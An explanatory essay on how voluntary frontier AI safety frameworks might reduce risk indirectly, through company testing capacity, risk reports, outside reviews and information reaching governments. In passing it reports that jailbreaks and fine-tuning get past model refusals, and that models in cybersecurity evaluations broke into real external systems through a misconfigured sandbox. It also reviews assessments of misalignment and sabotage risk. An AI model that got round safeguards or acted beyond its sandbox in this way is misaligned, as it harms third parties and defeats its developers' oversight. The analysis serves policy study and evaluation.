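# How voluntary AI safety frameworks might lower risk indirectly

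## What safety frameworks are and which of their effects are indirect

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will test those models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks cover risks of mass harm, chiefly from help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside human control. In the first framework, Anthropic (2023) described the scale of harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily. Some governments now require such a document, but developers still choose most of its contents.

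A framework can lower risk directly through its safeguards, the measures that make a given model less dangerous. For example, a developer might test a model, find that it could help a terrorist, and block that use. The people who proposed frameworks also hoped to change what other companies, officials and legislators do, and those changes could matter even if the safeguards did little.

### An if-then commitment on biological weapons

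Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability (the capability threshold), stated safeguards will be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The example is useful because he left out the commercial and legal considerations that shape a company's own text.

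The danger in the example is a model that can do the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could coach anybody through the work would remove that protection. The "if" therefore concerns a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

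The "then" requires two protections. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Neither protection is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals, and anybody who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training. A developer that cannot provide both protections must not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development as the model nears the threshold.

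Writing the threshold down is easier than finding out whether a model has crossed it. The ideal evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) would ask novices to build a weapon in a laboratory with the model's help, and compare their success with that of a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described substitutes, starting with the most demanding. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method when he wrote. A model that does badly on easy questions is very unlikely to be able to help someone build a weapon, but a good score doesn't settle whether it could. Some developers therefore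 apply the safeguards when a model comes close to the threshold, rather than waiting until it crosses.

After a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may still be able to release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a further threshold, which is whether the risk remaining with safeguards in place is acceptable. The developer makes that judgement about its own product.

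*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold at that time covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's covered "meaningful" help to a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measured the added harm against a world without generative AI. A developer that compares its model with a fixed point in the past cannot treat it as acceptable merely because a rival has released something equally dangerous. Comparing it with whatever is already on the market lets a developer keep up with careless competitors, but risk across the industry can then rise in small steps, which the Forum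 calls "risk creep".

A framework usually also has rules about how often the developer tests, who signs off on the results, what outsiders may see and how the company can change the text. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that all of them addressed safeguards for deployed models, accountability and future revisions, and eleven addressed protecting the weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The three without thresholds therefore had no "if" in the strict sense, and some frameworks have much less to enforce than the bioweapons example suggests.

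### From one proposal to a dozen frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, was consulting several parties on the idea during 2023 and published a general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, that September. METR said a good policy would cover five things: the capabilities that would make further development unsafe, the protections needed against them, the tests that would give early warning, the response if protections fell behind (including a pause), and a way for outsiders to check. METR also suggested that a company might continue its work instead of pausing if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, such as pressing for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was continuing and that its work was no longer safe. This exception resembles the later relative-risk clause, which lets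 a developer relax its safeguards if competitors release comparably risky models.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared, and Anthropic thanked METR's staff for their advice on it. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2, described the next level in detail, and promised to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It also promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to comply with the policy. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the smaller developer Magic in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way for outsiders to grade such frameworks from A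 to F.

Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists firms from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, France and Canada among the sixteen. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state at what point a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. The full text, in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to sharing with trusted bodies, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish.

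The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for missing the deadline. Four more companies joined later, and by late 2025 twelve had published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed four of the other six (Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute) as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written about AI that runs on its devices.

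Companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the company still describes it as voluntary. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model Astra came near the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Tracing a framework's effects therefore requires knowing which version was in force at the time.

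### What the authors hoped for

Hopes for indirect effects go back to the first documents. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies could serve as a "testbed" for later rules. In the process it described, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Third parties would compare and criticise the policies, while the developers learned from running the tests and improving their protections. Whoever wrote standards or regulations could eventually draw on practices that had held up in use and on people who knew how to carry them out. METR did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves. It also wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. METR edited that passage a month after publication because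 some readers feared that people would take the proposal for such a substitute.

When Anthropic announced its policy in the same month, it hoped for a "race to the top" in which competition would push developers to solve safety problems, and it offered the document as inspiration to policymakers and other companies. That November, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) presented the policy as a guide for other developers and a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation". Some had similar expectations of the Seoul commitments. In the British government's press release, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the developer xAI, thought the commitments would help prepare for domestic regulation, and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards.

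The fullest statement came later. When it revised its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed four mechanisms by which it had hoped the original would work, and judged that some had worked better than others:

- An "internal forcing function": by making safeguards a condition of training and launching models, the policy would press Anthropic's own staff to build them faster.
- A race to the top, in which other companies would adopt similar policies, and these would become industry standards or inform the law.
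- More agreement about risks. When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
- Preparation for later thresholds, at which the necessary safeguards (against misuse by a hostile state, for instance) would be beyond any single company. Anthropic hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help.

In his own account the same month, Karnofsky gave the frameworks three goals. They should make developers work on safeguards with urgency, create a testbed for practices that could feed into policy, and build common knowledge about the risks and possible responses. He added that these goals did not depend on ironclad promises, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own published standard, and a lawmaker would find it easier to require something that companies already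 did. Voluntary practice would be the floor for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best available option if it was weak. He said a long voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, although many critics took it to be the purpose.

Anthropic and Karnofsky are both judging their own work. Anthropic published its list while explaining why it was replacing some firm commitments with public goals. Karnofsky had helped to invent the idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the revision. People in that position may remember their aims in a way that suits the later result. The 2023 documents are a partial check, and they do include the aims of encouraging a race to the top and providing a testbed for regulation. The aim of building agreement about risk is harder to find in them. METR's nearest argument was that such policies should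 appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, but those groups could agree on a procedure and still disagree about the danger. Intentions are weak evidence about results, though the documents do show that nobody invented the indirect benefits afterwards to rescue a failing policy.

### Telling direct from indirect effects

A direct effect is a reduction in risk that comes from the safeguards a framework requires of the developer that adopts it. Refusing to deploy a model counts as the most extreme of these safeguards. An indirect effect is any increase or decrease in risk that the framework causes in another way.

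An effect of a safety framework is indirect if it would remain even if the promised safeguards turned out to be useless, so that any determined user could get past the filter and the security measures stopped no thief. An effect that would disappear in that case is direct. Anthropic's internal forcing function is direct by this test, because its purpose is to improve safeguards at Anthropic. The hoped-for influence of test evidence on governments is indirect, because a minister can learn from a test result even if the developer's filter fails.

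Outside assessments of frameworks have mostly covered their direct effects. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, for example, has an indicator called "causal pathways", one of three under its criterion of credibility. This indicator is about how a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. A framework's score on it therefore doesn't show whether the framework has had indirect effects, such as changing a law.

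Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to meet the stricter standard of its own policy on chemical and biological weapons. Any protection they give is a direct effect, since it would disappear if the classifiers failed.

The people who test the classifiers can reduce risk both directly and indirectly. Some of their work improves the present filter, and the risk this removes is a direct effect. They also know how to attack a filter, and they keep that skill even if the classifiers turn out to be useless, a failure they may well discover themselves. The effect is indirect when they use the skill on the next model or take it to a government institute or another company. Because one employee can have both kinds of effect, each effect has to be classified by how the work reduces the risk.

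The distinction between direct and indirect effects is even harder to apply when a rival copies Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Suppose a rival did so because of Anthropic's example and wrote the requirement into its own framework. The protection on the rival's model would be a direct effect of the rival's framework but an indirect effect of Anthropic's, since it could hold even if Anthropic's own classifiers were worthless. Anyone adding up the benefits across the industry must count that protection only once.

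The test separates direct from indirect paths, but the copying case shows that bad safeguards can weaken the indirect ones too. If a filter fails because the whole method is unsound, rivals' copies of it will also fail, and a law requiring it will not help. The only indirect benefits left are those that did not depend on the method, such as a duty to publish test results or an inspector with the power to ask for them. Bad safeguards can even raise risk indirectly if outsiders trust them and become less careful, so the definition covers both increases and decreases in risk.

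### Four routes, and what each must show

A route is a chain of causes that might produce an indirect effect. There are four main candidates. First, a framework commits a developer to regular testing, so the developer hires people and builds tools that can be useful well beyond the model being tested. Second, the test results reach officials, through public reports or privately, so governments learn sooner what models can do. Third, one developer's framework gives competitors a standard to match, and gives employees, customers and critics commitments to hold the developer to. Fourth, legislators who want to regulate the most capable models can copy from a text that companies have already tried out.

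Each of these effects is plausible as described, but it reduces risk only if all four links in its causal chain hold.

1. *The framework caused an intermediate change*, such as a new team, a report, a rival's policy or a clause in a bill. A job description or a drafting record that cites the framework would be good evidence.
2. *The change would not have come anyway.* The comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the frameworks not existed. If a framework only brought a change forward, it earns credit for the time gained.
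3. *The change altered somebody's decision.* A report that no official acts on has informed people without affecting risk.
4. *The decision lowered risk.* Officials who learn that a model has dangerous abilities may restrict it, or they may conclude that their country needs a more powerful one quickly.

The cause of a change often makes no difference to whether it happens, because something else would have brought it about anyway. Suppose a company sets up a biosecurity team and the memo approving it cites the company's safety framework. The framework caused the team to be set up, but if the company's insurers or a government customer would have insisted on the same team six months later, it added only six months of testing. There is reason to think that some of what the first frameworks required would also have happened without them. In July 2023, two months before the first framework, Anthropic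 and other developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that its measures for models of the time overlapped substantially with those commitments.

Chains of this kind are also less likely to work than they seem. If each of four steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are invented, and an unlikely route could still be worth a good deal if it led to a law binding every developer. But even strong evidence for one step does not show that the others will happen, and the early steps are usually easier to document.

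The same four links apply to indirect harm, with the last one reversed. The main possible harm is crowding out, in which voluntary action makes binding law seem less necessary and so weakens or delays it. To show that frameworks had raised risk this way, a critic would have to show that legislators held back because of them and would otherwise have passed a law that made people safer.

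## Building the capacity to test models inside companies

A developer that makes an if-then commitment has to find out what its models can do to know when the "if" applies. Supporters of frameworks argue that the company can reuse the staff, software and record-keeping habits it acquires for one threshold to test later models and to look for dangers that nobody foresaw in 2023. They also argue that managers who know more about a model will make different decisions about training, releasing or guarding it, and that these decisions will make a catastrophe less likely.

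Even good tests don't improve safety if managers ignore the testing team, and managers who trust a badly designed test may take more risk than they would have without it.

### How a public goal changed work at Anthropic

Karnofsky has given a detailed insider's account. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy.

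Anthropic wanted to make it very hard to get help from its models with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers could build filters to block such help, but engineers had to fit them into the production systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who should get an exemption. Partner firms that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people answered to different managers, had other priorities and disagreed about how dangerous the models were. By Karnofsky's account, the policy settled whether the company wanted this done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to make sure it happened. He believes that without something very like the policy, some staff would have made the work a priority and others would not, and the protection would have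 been weak because so many things had to go right at once.

The stronger filters are a direct effect. The indirect effect would be the experience of getting a large company to do something awkward for safety, which Karnofsky expects to be useful later against other kinds of misuse. But his account also contains evidence against this. When Anthropic turned to the next level of safeguards, which would have to withstand state-backed attackers, the urgency disappeared. The goals were so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Anthropic had evidently worked hard towards one difficult but achievable goal without learning to work hard towards whatever its policy required.

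Companies can also put this effort into the wrong work. The policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data can leave its network. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew people away from dull, general security work that would have helped against more threats.

### The habit of writing it down

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, and wrote a safeguards report for its board and the public on why it believed those protections met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting information from across the company showed staff where their protections were weakest and which parts of their argument mattered most. After publication, when colleagues discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters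 worked, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The prospect of justifying it in public made people hesitate, even though no rule forbade the change.

The practice then spread to other dangers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It described the work as practice for obligations that the policy might impose later, and was published with an internal review and one by METR. Since February 2026 the policy has required regular reports on the models' capabilities, the company's safeguards and the risk it judges to remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covered four kinds of danger and all the company's models, including those used only internally. The routine had begun with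 one threshold for biological and chemical weapons and outlasted it, which is the best evidence that capacity built for one purpose carries over to others.

But the routine missed a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that from May 2025, when it first deployed the filters, until April 2026, they had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Outside vendors, many with poor screening, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so finding a dangerous conversation would have required going back to the raw transcripts. The gap opened in the same month as the safeguards report and was still open when Anthropic published its February risk report, which did not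 cover those platforms.

Anthropic then had a model screen every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other failures of this kind were now more likely to exist. It raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

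Karnofsky is probably right that writing a report exposes weaknesses in the systems its writers think to ask about, but it did not help with a system they had forgotten. Regular reports did at least give Anthropic an occasion to correct its February rating in public, which it could not have done if it had never published one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picks out several other lapses from the August document, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

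### Other developers

Karnofsky describes only one company, whose founders already worried about catastrophic risk. He is also defending a policy he helped write, though he volunteers enough failures to make the successes more believable. Other developers also have frameworks, and the record of what they test is uneven.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, regularly grades developers in an index. The summer 2025 edition found that three of the seven companies it covered tested their models for dangerous capabilities. The gap between companies was wider for human uplift trials, the most demanding kind of test, in which researchers compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. The institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic and "None" for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers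 DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had frameworks by then, so having a framework evidently does not compel a company to run such a trial. But the index covers what companies report, and they can test without publishing. OpenAI had in fact released a study with human participants in January 2024.

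At least six companies have also employed somebody who could contribute to serious biological testing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) thank named employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for helping to design and run a laboratory trial held in the summer of 2025. The acknowledgements do not show whether the companies hired these people because of a framework, or how large their teams were.

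A company can lose some of this capacity when staff leave. In September 2026 the radio station WDBO carried a report that an Anthropic researcher was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. One resignation does not show how well a company can test its models, but the staff who care most about test results may be the first to leave if they think managers are disregarding those results.

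### When the tests give no clear answer

Even with the staff and the tools, a developer still needs informative tests. Anthropic had originally expected a model to cross a capability threshold at a recognisable moment, but in February 2026 it acknowledged that its models had instead entered a "zone of ambiguity".

A developer can take reassurance when a model fails the quick tests of biological knowledge, but learns little about the risk when it passes. Anthropic's models had started to pass most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, nor could it show that the risk was high.

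In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It said it did so as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high.

Testing changed a decision in this case because Anthropic had a rule to add safeguards even when results left it uncertain whether a model was dangerous. A developer that required proof of danger before acting could have run the same tests, got the same scores and carried on as before. The uncertain results also made a weak case for action by officials or other companies.

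### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The obvious way out of the zone was to gather more evidence. The trial by Hong and colleagues is close to the ideal experiment described earlier, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

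The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Other results suggest that the models helped. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the group without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a post hoc statistical model that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range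 ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI help made success less likely, to 2.62.

The range is so wide because very few participants completed the central tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a moderate one. The experiment was careful and expensive, yet it did not settle the question, and the paper appeared six months after the last session, when developers had already released stronger models. Anthropic raises the same problems with such studies in general.

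Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. It may have meant this one, which fits the description. Anthropic's employees helped with the work, and the Frontier Model Forum, of which the company is a member, funded it along with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The dates make the match less certain, because Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, and six days later Karnofsky was still calling the results of a large randomised trial "forthcoming". He may have written the passage earlier or had another trial in mind.

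*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying by October 2026 that the company has strong biological safeguards because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and because it had blocked possible attempts at misuse. This is hard to reconcile with the main result of the 2025 trial, so Amodei probably meant other trials, perhaps with newer models. He was defending the company's record at the time and gave no figures. If the later results are as he described them, continued testing eventually produced the stronger evidence that was missing in February.

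The trial also shows that organisations other than the developers can build testing capacity. Most of its authors work at Active Site, a separate organisation, and they learned from the trial how badly experts can misjudge what novices can do in a laboratory. They can apply that knowledge to any company's model.

### Pressure to find nothing

When a test result would trigger a burdensome obligation, the company has a reason to prefer a different result. Karnofsky writes that he experienced this at Anthropic. Under the company's policy before 2026, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold for weapons or for automating AI research would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would do the company great damage and the public little good. He described an enormous amount of pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards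 were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

The more that depends on a test result, the more reason managers have to read it, but also to pressure the people who produce it. This is a serious difficulty for lowering risk by building testing capacity inside companies. The 2026 revision moved Anthropic towards lighter consequences for test results. Karnofsky expected this to make reports franker, because they would only have to describe the risk and would no longer have to show that the company had met a standard.

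The first months under the new policy give him some support. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still justified the lower rating, so it could easily have kept that rating if it had only wanted good news. It had also asked one of its models to compare the draft with internal messages and documents, and it published the resulting review, which described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested" among senior staff.

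However, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to two thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is much harder to reach. Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A company can have good reasons to rewrite a definition that has proved vague, but a company under the pressure that Karnofsky described would also be expected to move a threshold that its model may already have passed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

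### What outside reviewers found

Independent review is the natural remedy for weaknesses in companies' assessments of their own models, and METR has now examined several of Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

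*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was also critical of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They thought the company's safeguards and alignment training contributed less. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

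METR had much wider access for its next two documents, both dated 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

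These reviews cast some doubt on the claim that frameworks have built good testing capacity. Anthropic's reporting is perhaps the most elaborate in the industry, yet outside reviewers who accepted its conclusions did not accept the arguments behind them. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the weak arguments have done no harm so far, but they will start to matter as models become more capable. In August, Anthropic reported that its clearest tests of research ability no longer registered improvements.

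Nobody yet knows how to do this well, which is part of the trouble. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, which would gain from a larger role for outside investigators, but the reviews support her claims. She also observes that companies learn about rivals' methods mainly from published reports, which rarely give enough detail to copy the work. Capacity built at one developer may therefore not spread to others.

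### Whether better testing led to safer decisions

The stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 are the clearest case of a test result leading a company to act. Other important decisions followed accidents. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after models misbehaved in a series of incidents.

Some of those incidents happened during the tests themselves, so the testing caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. All four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations that one outside partner had built. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection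 live. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

The aftermath is more favourable to the argument. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, when it discovered that its first search had missed a set of them. It then screened some 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Few organisations could search on that scale, and the ability to do so will be useful whatever the next accident is.

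### Whether companies would have tested anyway

Developers have reasons to test their models that are unrelated to safety frameworks. They sell programming ability, so they measure it, and the same measurements indicate much about whether a model can break into computers or speed up AI research. They also have to protect their own networks and want to avoid lawsuits and scandals. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 came before any framework, and OpenAI's human study of January 2024 appeared a month after the company's framework, so work on the study had almost certainly begun before the framework was released.

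The law now gives companies another reason to build this capacity. In its February risk report, Anthropic says that it addresses the requirements of California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in separate documents. For the kinds of assessment that such laws require, voluntary frameworks at most led companies to start the work a few years sooner.

Commercial motives don't explain biological testing as well. No customer pays to learn that a novice can grow cells with a model's help, and the resulting filters annoy customers whose requests they block. The public safeguards report and the later risk reports also caused Anthropic a good deal of embarrassment that its competitors avoided. The Next Web noted that, as of August 2026, no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

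That difference between companies also counts against the frameworks, since several of those rivals had one. Karnofsky accepts that most of a framework's effect depends on employees who take it seriously, and that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces its risk reports to be good. A company with such employees will tend to adopt a strict framework and to test its models thoroughly, and it might have done the testing without the framework. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks is the best evidence that the framework itself made a difference. The company already employed people who cared about misuse, but one of those closest to the work believes they would have failed without a declared goal to hold their colleagues to.

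## Informing governments about what models can do

A developer's test results can lower risk well beyond the company if they reach someone with the power to act. For a safety framework to help in this way, it must prompt a developer to run a test, and the result must reach officials. The officials must then learn something new from it and act in a way that makes a catastrophe less likely. Officials also hear about AI from newspapers, lobbyists, their own laboratories and accidents, so a government that becomes worried after a company publishes a document may have learned nothing from the framework behind it.

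### How results reach officials

Publication is the most open channel, because any official can read what developers publish. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model and how they tested it. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. The public versions of these documents leave out some details. For its report on the risk of misalignment in one recent model, Anthropic asked reviewers inside and outside the company whether the omissions were appropriate.

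Companies can also promise to share information with governments privately, as the signatories of the Seoul commitments did. Outsiders seldom find out whether a company has kept such a promise.

Under a testing agreement, officials examine the model themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced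 or removed so testers can measure the model's full ability. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, also under voluntary arrangements.

Safety frameworks may have had little to do with these agreements. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and signed with CAISI two years later, though NIST calls the new collaborations "expanded", which suggests some earlier contact. NIST credited the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and did not mention company frameworks. A framework can help by giving a company evaluation staff who know how to work with the government's testers, but a company that hopes to sell to federal agencies would want to cooperate even without one.

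### Biological safeguards and the California Report

Frameworks clearly influenced a report written for the governor of California. In September 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, and asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should approach such models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out of that study on 17 June 2025. Anthropic had activated its stricter biological protections for Claude Opus 4 the month before.

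Bommasani and colleagues wrote that, even since their draft of March 2025, evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and that people could lose control of AI systems. They relied heavily on what companies had reported about their own models, and most of the statements they picked out placed a model on the scale in its developer's framework. In February, OpenAI had rated one of its models "Medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. In April, it wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would take them over its "high" threshold. In February, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter protections, and it added them in May. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with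 cyberattacks.

The California Report cites Anthropic's announcement through the model's system card. It could cite only earlier warnings from OpenAI, not an equivalent announcement, because OpenAI first applied its stronger biological safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent.

The frameworks helped make test results understandable to non-specialists. A company can describe its tests without a framework, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, six months before the first framework appeared. But a policy scholar who is not a biologist learns little from a score on a biology test, and can more easily use a statement that the next model may need a higher level of protection.

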